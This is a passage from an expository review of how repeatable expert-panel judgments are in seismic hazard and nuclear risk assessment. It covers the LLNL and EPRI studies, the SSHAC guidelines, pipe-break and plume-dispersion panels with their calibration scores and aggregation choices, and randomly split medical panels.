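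| Nuclear sites | Typical ratio (median), all experts | Typical ratio, without Expert 5 | Average ratio, all experts | Average ratio, without Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| On rock | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| On soil | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| All except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

At a typical site, LLNL's median was about 1.7 times EPRI's. That is a small difference for such a rare event, because the National Research Council puts the uncertainty within the studies at a factor of five or more for damaging levels of shaking. The average ratio was higher because the studies disagreed much more at a minority of sites, particularly those on the Gulf Coast and those on soil, for which only LLNL had corrected.

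In the Department of Energy's figures, removing Expert 5 almost eliminates the typical gap. One of LLNL's sixteen experts could affect the median this much because 11 source experts and five ground-motion experts made 55 pairs, and Expert 5 was in 11 of them. If those 11 pairs gave the highest hazard and all pairs counted equally, they would have filled everything above the 80th percentile. Removing them would make the old 40th percentile the new median, and would lower the 85th percentile and the mean by much more. The Department of Energy reports that LLNL had recognised by 1987 that this expert's input could dominate the upper percentiles.

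For sites with results from both studies, the department advised using the median curves and leaving out Expert 5. This gave engineers a stable number, but it is weak evidence that the two panels agreed, because an analyst who can choose the statistic and drop an expert after seeing both results has a good chance of making them match. The department also suspected that EPRI, with only three ground-motion models, had understated how uncertain the shaking was, so LLNL's wider range was not necessarily worse.

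### LLNL asks its experts again

In 1992 and 1993, LLNL consulted its experts again, using a revised procedure, because of how the original questionnaires had asked about earthquake frequency.

Seismologists usually describe this frequency with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship,

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m$$

where $N(m)$ is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ or more in a zone. The value of $a$ sets the overall level of activity, and $b$ determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. The questionnaires in the 1980s had asked each expert for $a$ and $b$, and for the uncertainty in each.

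That sounds harmless, but few people can judge what a given uncertainty in $b$ implies for large earthquakes. If the analyst varies $a$ and $b$ independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, the variance of the logarithm is

$$\operatorname{Var}[\log_{10} N(m)] = \sigma_a^2 + m^2\sigma_b^2.$$

The second term grows with the square of the magnitude. If $\sigma_a = 0.3$ and $\sigma_b = 0.1$ (again invented figures), the standard deviation at magnitude 4 is 0.5, and if the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the mean rate is 1.9 times the median rate. At magnitude 7 the standard deviation is 0.76 and the mean is 4.7 times the median. The expert may never have intended to imply this. In practice $a$ and $b$ tend to rise together, since a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply to match the observed number of small earthquakes, and ignoring this correlation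 exaggerates the uncertainty about large ones.

The new procedure replaced the questionnaires with interviews. Before the interview, each expert received curves showing how often earthquakes had occurred in the instrumental record of the last 30 to 40 years and in the historical record of about 300 years, along with the curves that their own earlier answers implied. LLNL then asked directly for the number of earthquakes, with upper and lower bounds, at magnitude 3.75 and at the magnitude three quarters of the way from there to the largest the expert thought possible (about 6.2 for an expert whose maximum was 7).

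The experts' preferred values hardly changed, and their maximum magnitudes generally didn't either, but their uncertainty shrank considerably at all magnitudes. According to Sobel, updating these inputs alone reduced the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of about five.

This is some of the best evidence in the episode, because the experts were the same and there was little new data. The experts also saw the observed earthquake rates next to their old answers, so it isn't a perfect test of the question format. Still, their best guesses stayed roughly the same, and the mean hazard fell fivefold because they expressed their uncertainty differently. A risk model that depends on the mean can therefore be unstable even when the experts' best guesses are stable.

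The ground-motion results are harder to interpret because the research and the procedure both changed, and their effects can't be separated. LLNL held a workshop on the latest research, then asked each expert how hard the ground would shake in specific cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 km away. Updating these inputs reduced the mean hazard by as much as a factor of ten at some sites and not at all at others.

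Updating both sets of inputs lowered LLNL's estimates of mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. Sobel reports that this brought them closer to EPRI's, with the largest remaining differences at sites on soil and sites with little seismic activity. According to the National Research Council, the differences shrank from orders of magnitude to "small factors", which it considered satisfactory given the other uncertainties.

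Sobel writes that the update was not meant to close the gap. But EPRI's results had been public since 1989, so the update was not a blind repeat. The convergence also doesn't show that EPRI had been right. Even for weak shaking of 0.05 g, LLNL's median estimate for the Arkansas plant is about one occurrence in 1,900 years, so a few decades of records at one plant cannot show which study was more accurate.

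### Whether procedure caused the difference

In early 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how to conduct seismic hazard studies. Some of the sponsors had originally wanted it to reconcile the LLNL and EPRI studies, but the committee decided that a better method for future studies would be more useful. Under its charter, the committee was to write guidelines detailed enough that different organisations applying them independently would get comparable results.

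The committee published its guidelines in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). In the abstract, the committee gives as its most important conclusion that differences between hazard studies "are due to procedural rather than technical differences". In the body of the work, it more cautiously names both the inputs and the procedures as key reasons for the gap in the means, and concedes that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation. The committee also did not try to trace the errors in either study.

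LLNL compared the studies in 1987 and attributed the gap between their results to different cut-offs for small earthquakes, different ground-motion models and the correction for soil. The National Research Council accepted that this accounted for the gap, but objected that it didn't explain why competent analysts with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

These explanations are compatible, because a ground-motion model is a technical choice, and a procedure that leaves one expert's model unchallenged lets that choice dominate the result. LLNL's second elicitation supports the committee's view, but only for LLNL's own numbers. Nobody put EPRI's teams through LLNL's procedure, or LLNL's experts through EPRI's, so the general claim that procedure causes such differences goes further than the evidence. The National Research Council had asked the committee to document how it drew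 its lessons from past studies, and complained that the final version neither gave the details nor cited any past studies besides these two.

### The SSHAC procedure

The committee defined four levels of study and illustrated them with a bridge in southeastern Illinois whose engineers want to know how it would withstand the shaking expected once in 500 years. In a Level 1 study, a technical integrator (one person or a small team) reads the published research and decides how much weight to give each view. At Level 2, the integrator also contacts the researchers. If one argues that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, the integrator asks how that researcher dated the past earthquakes and determined that they were large. At Level 3, the integrator brings the researchers together in workshops to challenge one another, but still makes the final judgement. Only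 a Level 4 study, the most expensive kind, collects estimates from a panel of experts. A technical facilitator/integrator runs the panel's discussions and combines its estimates.

The level of a study affects what repeating it would test. At Levels 1 to 3, a repeat would use a second integrator, who could reach different conclusions from the first after listening to the same researchers. At Level 4, the panel and the person running it could both affect the result.

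Budnitz and colleagues thought that confusion about what experts were supposed to be doing had caused much of the trouble in earlier studies. They therefore separated several roles:

- A proponent argues for a particular theory.
- A resource expert knows a particular dataset or method, for example from having mapped the faults near the site.
- An evaluator weighs all the competing theories and gives each some degree of credence.
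- An integrator estimates how the whole expert community would divide its credence.

A person can take different roles at different times, but a panel member who keeps defending a favourite model is not doing an evaluator's job. The facilitator may ask that member to leave, under rules the panel has discussed in advance.

Each expert on a Level 4 panel studies the data, hears the proponents, and gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty. Each then estimates what the informed technical community as a whole would say. The formal goal is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that community would have if it carried out the study itself.

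The committee wanted the experts to agree on a probability distribution that represents the community, though it did not expect them to agree about earthquakes themselves. It considered this the easiest of four kinds of consensus. The other three were agreement on a single model or value, on a probability distribution, and on a distribution that represents the panel. In the committee's trial workshops on ground motion, experts who would have picked different models if allowed only one gave remarkably similar weights when they could spread them across all the models. This is encouraging, but the experts had just spent days discussing the models with one another. Their agreement shows only that the spread within one panel was small. A second panel could still converge on a different answer, as the malware pilot showed.

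The procedure also includes checks on the width of each expert's range. If the range is narrower than the spread of the panel's estimates, the facilitator asks whether the expert really thinks colleagues whose estimates fall outside it are wrong. The facilitator also challenges ranges far wider than that spread. Both checks push an expert's stated uncertainty towards the amount of disagreement on the panel. This suits the goal of representing a range of opinion, but it can hide a doubt that everyone shares, such as whether all the available models have the same flaw.

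### What to do with an outlier

The committee admitted that outliers were a primary motivation for the new procedure. In an earlier study, one expert had assigned a probability of 1 to earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, throughout a region of the United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that opinion gets a fifth of the weight and can dominate the combined estimate. Yet an analyst who reduces its weight is overruling an expert whom the study chose for being as well qualified as the others.

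When one of five panelists holds an unusual view, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, suggest asking the panel how many other experts share it, because the goal is to represent the wider community. If even the outlier agrees that it might be one in a hundred, the view gets a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. The weight therefore depends on how common the view is, whereas in the classical method it depends on how well the expert does on calibration questions.

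In the invented example with estimates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 in a million, this reduces the mean from 220 to about 35. The 1997 guidelines also describe a more modest calculation, which adds $n-1$ imagined newcomers to a panel of $n$ experts, all sharing the views of everyone except the outlier. The outlier's weight then falls from $1/n$ to $1/(2n-1)$, or from 1/5 to 1/9 on a panel of five. The mean would be 133, nearly four times the mean with a weight of 1/100. Two panels could therefore hear the same five opinions, follow the same principle and still reach very different means, because one of them imagined a larger community of people who disagree with the outlier.

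Budnitz and colleagues designed the procedure so that equal weights would usually be appropriate. The rule for unequal weights applies only if an estimate is far from the others and the expert cannot support it with data or reasoning that convinces the other experts. For equal weights, the experts should be equally credible, fairly represent the community, and be either independent or equally dependent on one another. Full independence is unrealistic for people who read the same journals, so the facilitator instead tries to maximise the overlap in their data, models and reasoning. This leaves the panel with fewer independent opinions, but it might bring different panels closer together if they all used the same materials.

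The facilitator may sometimes abandon numerical weights. The 1997 guidelines give the example of two experts whose distributions differ because one considers a piece of evidence convincing and the other considers it irrelevant. The facilitator may conclude that the evidence probably doesn't matter for low values but could for moderate ones, and draw a new curve, which the experts then criticise. The result may well be more sensible than a plain average, but it is less repeatable because another facilitator could reasonably draw a different curve from the same evidence.

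### Whether a panel can represent a community

The National Research Council was impressed by the facilitated panels and called the advice on choosing and guiding experts the committee's most important message. However, it was "not sure that experts can truly assess the view" of the whole informed community on every relevant issue. It also found some of the statistical methods too sophisticated for the data, and suggested that combining estimates by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula.

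The doubt about the community's view concerns a central part of the procedure. The committee itself says that experts base their second-stage answers largely on what they learned from the other panel members in the first stage. If a panel contains several sceptics, its members are likely to think that the community is sceptical too. The second-stage results would then still depend on who was on the panel.

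A survey of seismologists could not settle the matter, because the community in question is partly hypothetical. It consists of experts who have all had the same data and the same opportunity for discussion as the panel. Only the members of another panel that goes through the same process meet that description, so parallel panels are the natural test of whether the procedure achieves its goal. Budnitz and colleagues did not run parallel panels, and when they published their guidelines, nobody had yet carried out the full Level 4 procedure.

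The wording of the goal later changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) keep the centre, body and range, but apply them to "technically defensible interpretations". Experts no longer have to guess what absent colleagues would say. The change also affects minority views, because a theory held by one expert in a hundred is a very small part of what the community thinks but may still be defensible.

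To produce repeatable results, two panels no longer need to agree about how many people hold a view, but they do need to agree about which views are defensible and how much weight each deserves, which is just as much a difficult judgement. The new goal is also harder to check by comparing panels. Under the community version, a disagreement between two panels would imply that at least one had misjudged the community, whereas under the newer version each could maintain that the other had misjudged which views are defensible.

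### The promise of stability

The committee wanted results that would be stable for five to ten years, or until significant new technical information appeared. This implies that a repeat study in that period should give similar results. The LLNL and EPRI results show how difficult this is to test, because many things tend to change at once between studies.

| Comparison | Experts | Procedure | Evidence | Difference at 0.2 g |
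|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLNL and EPRI, 1980s | Different | Different | Much the same | LLNL's median 1.7 times EPRI's at a typical site, means further apart |
| LLNL's earthquake-source inputs, 1989 and 1993 | Same | Different | Mostly the same | Mean fell about fivefold |
| LLNL's ground-motion inputs, 1989 and 1993 | Same | Different | New research | Mean fell by a factor of 1 to 10 |

LLNL's mean hazard would clearly have failed a five-year standard. The exception for new information might excuse the part of the change that came from ground motion, but not the fivefold drop from the earthquake-source inputs, which happened with almost no new data. This is evidence against the questionnaires of the 1980s, not against the committee's procedure, which did not yet exist. Something other than the experts changed in all three comparisons, so even this well-documented disagreement cannot show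 how much an estimate depends on who is on the panel.

The exception also makes the promise hard to disprove. Some new dataset or model will nearly always have appeared between two studies, and a defender of the first can attribute the whole difference in results to it. To find out how much of the difference comes from changing the experts, the second panel would first have to estimate the hazard from the first panel's evidence, and only then see the new material.

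Practitioners have since used the procedure in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, and for volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The updated guidelines draw on this experience, particularly for Level 3, which the 1997 version had covered in much less detail than Level 4. They also set out when to replace, revise or refine an existing study. A new team that starts from scratch provides a real test of stability, but a team that refines an earlier study inherits many of its judgements, so its results will probably be similar.

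Because the experts in the second ground-motion workshop had agreed so closely, the National Research Council suggested developing their work into a standard ground-motion model for the eastern United States. Later studies could then use the model without questioning a new set of experts each time, until new data or theory called for a revision. This would remove one of the main sources of difference between LLNL and EPRI and save a good deal of effort, but any error in the model would affect all of those studies.

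## Repeated judgments in nuclear plant risk assessment

A seismic hazard curve is one of many inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often a nuclear plant will have a serious accident and how much harm the accident would do. Analysts write out the sequences of events that could release radioactive material, estimate how often each sequence starts and how likely each further failure is, and multiply these numbers. As an invented example, suppose a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails to hold the release one time in ten. The sequence would occur once in 100 million years of operation. Operating records can supply some of the numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. For very rare events, such as the rupture of the largest pipes, analysts have to rely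 partly on expert judgment.

In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants. Its four parts covered how often accidents start, how they progress inside the plant, how much radioactive material escapes, and how that material affects people outside. Gregory and Harper, of Sandia National Laboratories, report that NUREG-1150 used an extensive expert review to describe the uncertainty in many important inputs to the first three parts, but that the only uncertainty it included in the fourth was variation in the weather. Its ranges for harm to the public therefore left out uncertainty about how widely a plume spreads and how dangerous a given dose is. A second set of experts following the same plan could have closely reproduced those ranges while leaving out the same uncertainty.

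Later studies used expert panels to assess the pipe breaks that start an accident and the accident's consequences outside the plant. Two Dutch panels on the spread of a plume come close to a true replication.

### Pipe breaks and the choice of average

A break in a reactor's cooling pipes causes a loss-of-coolant accident. American rules require the emergency cooling system to handle any break up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe. In the 2000s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered basing this requirement on a smaller break, which would make sense only if larger breaks were rare enough.

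Operating experience cannot settle how rare large pipe breaks are. The first systematic study of pipe failures at nuclear plants, published in 1975, had data from fewer than 200 reactor-years and took its frequencies mainly from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for the length of pipe. Even 3,000 reactor-years without a certain kind of break would rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The frequencies that matter for the largest pipes may be far lower.

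The NRC therefore turned to an expert panel, whose results it published in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. The panelists trained for the task, met as a group, and then gave their estimates individually. Each assessed the factors that contribute to breaks, such as the ageing of materials, and quantified them, with uncertainties. The analysts used these answers to calculate each panelist's total break frequencies for two types of reactor, six sizes of break and three periods in a plant's life, before combining the panelists' results into a group estimate.

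The pipe panelists generally agreed about the important technical issues and the causes of breaks, but their frequency estimates varied much more. In the malware pilot, the two groups had disagreed about the reasons as well. Two panels might write nearly identical rationales and still supply the risk model with very different estimates, so comparing rationales is a poor substitute for comparing the estimates themselves.

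The NRC study then varied several of the analysts' choices, including the shape of the distributions, the correlations between answers, and a correction for overconfidence. The group estimates were most sensitive to the aggregation method. The geometric mean gave results close to the median panelist's, while the arithmetic mean and a mixture of the panelists' distributions both gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles.

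The geometric mean of $n$ estimates is the $n$th root of their product, and its logarithm is the average of their logarithms. In an invented example, a panel of five people estimates the number of breaks per million years, and each of two variants replaces one panelist with someone else.

| Panel | Estimates | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
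| New highest member | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 100 | 1.55 | 20.9 |
| New lowest member | 0.01, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62 | 2.9 |

Replacing the panel member who gave the highest risk estimate with someone whose estimate is ten times higher raises the arithmetic mean sevenfold, but the geometric mean by a factor of only 1.6. Replacing the member who gave the lowest estimate with someone whose estimate is ten times lower reduces the geometric mean by the same factor and barely changes the arithmetic mean.

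The gap between the two averages also grows quickly with disagreement. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for a large panel

$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The arithmetic mean is 1.8 times the geometric mean when one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three, and 14 times when it corresponds to a factor of ten. Two analysts with the same expert answers could therefore report frequencies more than ten times apart if one used the arithmetic mean and the other used the geometric mean.

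The upper end of a mixture depends even more on one person. On a panel of five with equal weights, each member contributes a fifth of the combined distribution. If one member's range lies entirely above the others', the panel's 95th percentile is that member's 75th percentile, because the top quarter of that member's fifth is 5% of the total.

The geometric mean is therefore probably the better choice for repeatability. But as in the seismic example, a risk model needs the arithmetic mean if the panelists are equally likely to be right. Using the geometric mean of 0.98 instead of the arithmetic mean of 2.9 would then understate the expected harm by a factor of about three. Giving less influence to high estimates can improve repeatability, but it may also discard the possibility that matters most.

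According to the NRC, the geometric means were generally consistent with earlier estimates and with operating experience, except where specific concerns about ageing supported an increase. This is reassuring, but it isn't the same as agreement between two panels. One earlier set of estimates that the study was meant to help replace came from a report on accidents and malfunctions at American plants between 1987 and 1995. The elicitation was also meant to consolidate operating experience, so its panelists had that experience in front of them. Their agreement with it shows that they did not depart from the record without a reason. That is a much weaker result than reaching the same frequencies without having seen the record. For the largest breaks, the calculation above also shows that a very wide range of frequencies would be consistent with the record.

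The study compares a few analysts as well as panelists. Bengt Lydell, William Galyean, David Harris and Vic Chapman each worked out results for the same set of piping base cases, which described particular pipes under stated conditions. The base-case work compared frequencies from operating experience with those from probabilistic fracture mechanics, which simulates how cracks grow until a pipe leaks or breaks. Comparing analysts tests how people carry out a calculation, while repeating a panel tests the whole procedure, including who is on the panel and what its members tell one another. If analysts reach different answers for the same pipe, a panel briefed on only one answer may be overconfident.

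Because the aggregation method mattered so much, the NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose. When its staff chose a break size for the proposed rule, they considered all the sensitivity results, not just the summary estimates. That was sensible for a single decision, but later users had to choose for themselves which frequencies to use. Analysts have since derived pipe-break frequencies for standard plant models from the study in several ways and obtained different values, so two risk models based on the same panel can use different numbers.

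### Two Dutch panels on the spread of a plume

Once radioactive material has escaped, the harm depends on where the wind takes it, which models predict only roughly. Gregory and Harper describe a 1981 test at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory in which researchers released a non-radioactive tracer gas and compared its measured concentration in the air with the predictions of three models. Even the most sophisticated model, which took account of the terrain and the wind field, could not accurately reproduce the measured pattern, so someone has to judge how wrong such a model might be.

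Two Dutch expert panels assessed atmospheric dispersion at about the same time. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists them as TUD, after Delft University of Technology, and TNO, after the Dutch applied research organisation. The TUD panel had 11 experts and the TNO panel had seven. Each panel answered 58 questions, 36 of which had known answers, and both sets of results went into the same 1991 study. The matching totals suggest that the panels answered the same questions, though Cooke and Goossens do not say so. If they did, this is a rare case of two panels estimating the same physical quantities under the classical method.

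Cooke and Goossens report the panels' accuracy but not their estimates. Each expert gave a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question, and the analysts counted how many known answers fell into each of the four resulting intervals. If the stated ranges are right, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the ranges are right, so a score near zero indicates poor calibration.

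With equal weights, the TUD panel's combined estimates scored 0.71 and the TNO panel's scored 0.32. The score is very sensitive, and moving two of the 36 answers can halve it. If 3, 15, 15 and 3 answers fall into the four intervals, the score is 0.68, but if the counts are 4, 16, 13 and 3, it is 0.34. A panel with perfectly accurate ranges would also score 0.32 or lower about a third of the time, so there is no good evidence here that one panel was better calibrated than the other.

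When the analysts gave more weight to the experts who did well on the questions with known answers, the scores were 0.68 and 0.69. This close match is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts chose the weights using the same 36 questions they then used to score the result. The weights may do worse on new questions, just as models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them.

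Good calibration on both panels limits how much they can disagree. If each panel's 90% range contains the true value on nine questions out of ten, both ranges contain it on at least eight out of ten, so they must overlap on those questions. But the overlap can be slight. One panel might estimate a concentration between 1 and 100 with a median of 5, and the other between 3 and 300 with a median of 50. Both ranges would contain a true value of 20, but a model that used only the medians would produce results that differed by a factor of ten.

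The width of the ranges would help show how large such a gap could have been, but the published scores can't be compared fairly. In the classical method, the information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is relative to a background range, which the analyst sets wide enough to cover every answer from that panel. One expert's extreme answer would therefore widen the background range and make the other experts look more precise. For this reason, Cooke and Goossens warn against comparing information scores between studies.

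They offered the anonymised data to other researchers. Anyone with both sets of answers could pair the 58 questions, check that the wording matched, and calculate the log ratio of the medians for each one. They could also check whether the panels agreed as closely on the 22 questions without known answers as on the 36 with known answers. This would be much cheaper than recruiting two new panels.

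### The joint American and European panels

In 1991, the NRC and the Commission of the European Communities began a much larger study of accident consequences. Each had sponsored a new computer code for calculating the harm from a radioactive release, MACCS in the United States and COSYMA in Europe, and they wanted to know how uncertain the results were. The study used eight panels with a total of 70 experts, who gave their answers as probability distributions. The sets of questions ranged from 77 items on plume dispersion to 505 on deposited material and the radiation doses from it.

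Gregory and Harper explain that in earlier studies of consequence uncertainty on both sides of the Atlantic, the model developers had written most of the distributions themselves. For most quantities, the new panels therefore provided a second uncertainty estimate, but the first had not come from a panel. Developers know their model's weaknesses well but may be reluctant to say that its inputs could be badly wrong. Comparing their ranges with a panel's would mix up the effect of a formal protocol with the effect of asking different people.

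The study did compare the dispersion panel's answers with the values already in the two codes. One such value is the horizontal spread of the plume, which both codes calculate with a power law,

$$\sigma_y = a\,x^{b}$$

where $x$ is the distance from the release and $a$ and $b$ are constants. In moderately stable weather, at 1, 3 and 10 km, both codes' values for $\sigma_y$ lay between the 5th percentile and the median of the panel's combined distribution. The panel therefore thought that the plume was probably wider than either code assumed. Other things being equal, a plume twice as wide has half the concentration along its centre line but reaches more people, so the effect on the total harm could go either way.

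Different teams developed MACCS and COSYMA, so without the panel's estimates, the agreement between the two codes would have seemed to confirm their values. But the panel's range included both values, so its estimates are not strong evidence that the codes were wrong.

The study asked the experts only about physical quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as the concentration of a substance at a certain distance. It did not ask them for $a$ and $b$. LLNL had made the same change to its earthquake questions in its second elicitation, and the mathematical problem is almost identical. If an analyst treats the uncertainties in $a$ and $b$ as independent, then

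$$\operatorname{Var}[\ln \sigma_y] = \operatorname{Var}[\ln a] + (\ln x)^2\operatorname{Var}[b].$$

If an expert gives $b$ a standard deviation of 0.05, this alone implies an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 in the width of the plume at a distance of 1 km, measured as 1,000 metres. If the analyst measures the same distance in kilometres, $x$ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the uncertainty in $b$ contributes nothing. The expert's real uncertainty about the plume doesn't depend on the unit, but two teams could question the same person using different units and get different ranges without either noticing.

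Experts who do not use the code or believe in its equations can still answer questions about measurable quantities. Cooke and Goossens report that the institutes that had built and maintained the models of radioactive material in soil, plants and animals could not supply a single expert able to quantify the uncertainty in the models' transfer coefficients. Experts could quantify the uncertainty in quantities that the models predict. The analysts then had to work backwards to find distributions for the coefficients that would reproduce the experts' answers. A second team might carry out this added step differently, so a repeat study should compare the experts' direct answers as well as the final inputs to the code.

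### How the later panels scored

The joint study covered dispersion and dry deposition (the settling of airborne material onto surfaces without rain), two subjects on which Dutch panels had already given estimates. The lists of questions differed, so comparing the panels cannot establish whether the estimates changed, but Cooke and Goossens give calibration scores for all the panels.

| Panel | Experts | Questions | With known answers | Score, equal weights | Score, performance weights |
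|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, TUD | 11 | 58 | 36 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Dispersion, TNO | 7 | 58 | 36 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Dispersion, joint study | 8 | 77 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Dry deposition, TUD | 4 | 56 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Dry deposition, joint study | 8 | 87 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 |

Small errors are easier to detect with more questions, so the scores need adjusting before they can be compared. Reducing the Dutch dispersion panels to the equivalent of 23 questions, with the method that Cooke and Goossens describe, raises their equal-weight scores to about 0.83 and 0.52. The joint panel's score of 0.15 is lower, but a panel with perfectly accurate ranges would do that badly about one time in seven, so all three dispersion panels could well have been sound.

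By contrast, the joint panel on dry deposition, which combined eight experts from several countries with equal weights, gave estimates that were consistently too low. Thirteen of the 14 known answers were above its combined median. If each answer had been equally likely to fall on either side, and the questions were independent, 13 or more would be above the median about once in 1,000 times. This may be an example of the shared error $s$ from the first section. The known answers came from measurements that did not match the exact conditions in the study's main questions, so the error on those questions could be smaller or larger.

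The Dutch deposition panel had scored a respectable 0.34 a few years earlier. Its experts faced different test questions, so the score doesn't show that they knew more. Distinguishing better experts from easier questions would require testing the panels on the same known quantities.

The worst result came from the joint panel on the movement of radioactive material through soil. It had 31 questions with known answers, and both ways of combining the experts scored 0.0001, as did the best individual. A re-analysis found no satisfactory explanation. Cooke and Goossens, who count four experts on this panel, blamed the small number of people and bad luck. Bad luck in the choice of experts is more plausible than bad luck in the answers, since accurate ranges would do this badly only once in 10,000 times. If the choice of experts was the problem, another four specialists would probably do much better.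 If a second panel did just as badly on the same questions, the fault would more likely lie with the questions or with what the whole field believed.

### When one expert becomes the panel

Performance weighting raises the joint deposition panel's score from 0.001 to 0.52 (last column of the table) by giving one expert all the weight. One expert also received all the weight on the Dutch deposition panel, so comparing the two panels under this rule means comparing two people, however many others took part.

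The performance-weighted estimate is quite often a single expert's, as it was in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review. They argue that the other members still have value because the result can survive the loss of an expert. That is true if the second-best expert would have given a similar estimate. Otherwise, the panel's answer could depend on whether the best expert accepted the invitation.

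Analysts can get some idea of an estimate's reproducibility without a second panel by removing one expert, or one question with a known answer, at a time and recalculating. Cooke and Goossens did so for a Dutch study of office rents, in which three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 such questions. One portfolio manager had all the weight in the combined estimate. When any one of eight of these questions was removed, a second manager qualified for some of the weight, and the estimate changed by an amount comparable to the differences between the experts. A repeat panel that used its own set of questions with known answers could therefore get a different result even with the same five people.

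Removing experts one at a time is a limited substitute for repeating the assessment. It can show that an estimate depends heavily on one person, but not what someone outside the panel would have said. If all five experts share an assumption, the check won't reveal how much the estimate depends on it.

The joint study weighted its experts equally, mainly for political reasons rather than for accuracy. Cooke and Goossens describe its selection of experts as a search for political consensus, in which different interests have equal representation and an equal share in the result. A repeat of such a panel would have to preserve that balance, because a group drawn only from American laboratories would represent different sponsors. The seismic committee aimed to represent the informed community, so a repeat of its panel would instead need a fresh sample of that community.

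Cooke and Goossens prefer a third arrangement, which they call rational consensus. The parties agree on the aggregation rule before they know what it will produce, and anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method violated a scientific requirement. This would prevent anyone from choosing the median and excluding an inconvenient expert after seeing two studies disagree, as the Department of Energy did with LLNL's Expert 5. For the pipe-break panel, it would have meant choosing between the geometric and arithmetic means in advance, separately for each use of the estimates. The panel's members would have been no more typical of their field, but a second panel could have followed the same rule.

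## Parallel panels in medicine, public health and environmental science

In most of the earthquake and nuclear comparisons, more than the membership changed from one panel to the next. Medical researchers have run better-controlled tests by randomly dividing a pool of experts into several panels and giving each panel the same task. The panels agreed more than chance would predict, but replacing one panel's conclusions with another's could still make a large practical difference. These panels chose between categories rather than estimating the quantities that a risk model needs. Later panels on food-borne disease and melting ice did estimate quantities, but under less controlled conditions.

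### Four panels and eleven features

Researchers use the term "continuous quality improvement" so loosely that two studies of it in hospitals may describe entirely different programmes. *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011) reports on four panels run at the same time to settle the definition. The researchers recruited 119 people and randomly divided them into two panels of about 20 and two of about 40, each with a similar mix of practitioners and academics. Participants did not know how many panels there were.

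Each panel rated the importance of eleven possible features on a five-point scale, discussed the results for a week on an anonymous online board, and then rated the features again. A feature counted as part of the definition if more than two thirds of the panel rated it 4 or 5.

After the discussion, all four panels accepted three of the features and rejected two. They split three to one on five others and two to two on the last.

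Agreement on five features out of eleven is hard to interpret without knowing how often the panels would have agreed by chance. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share to expect if each panel had accepted the same number of features but picked them at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. One of the large panels accepted eight features and the other accepted seven, and they gave the same verdict on eight of the eleven, so $p_o$ is 0.727. By chance they would both have accepted a given feature with probability $\frac{8}{11} \times \frac{7}{11}$ and both rejected it with probability $\frac{3}{11} \times \frac{4}{11}$, which makes $p_e$ 0.562. Kappa is then $0.165 / 0.438$, or 0.38.

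Kappa across all four panels was 0.36. Values between 0.2 and 0.4 conventionally count as "fair" agreement, and the researchers had decided to treat fair or better agreement as acceptable.

The study provides very little evidence about the effect of panel size. Kappa was 0.24 between the two small panels and 0.38 between the large ones, but that is a difference of one feature, since the small panels agreed on seven of the eleven features and the large ones on eight. One small panel and one large panel agreed on all eleven. (The published total for that small panel is seven accepted features, but the other results only add up if it was eight.)

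After discussion, the average distance of members' ratings from their panel's median fell in 36 of 43 comparisons, so the panels became more united internally. Yet the number of features on which all four panels gave the same verdict fell from seven to five, and kappa, calculated the same way, fell from 0.58 for the first ratings to 0.36 for the final ones. Some of this could be chance, because one or two people can push a feature across the two-thirds line and a few participants dropped out between the rounds. But the mock juries showed the same pattern, and here the panels were random samples from a single pool.

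### Three panels judge the same operations

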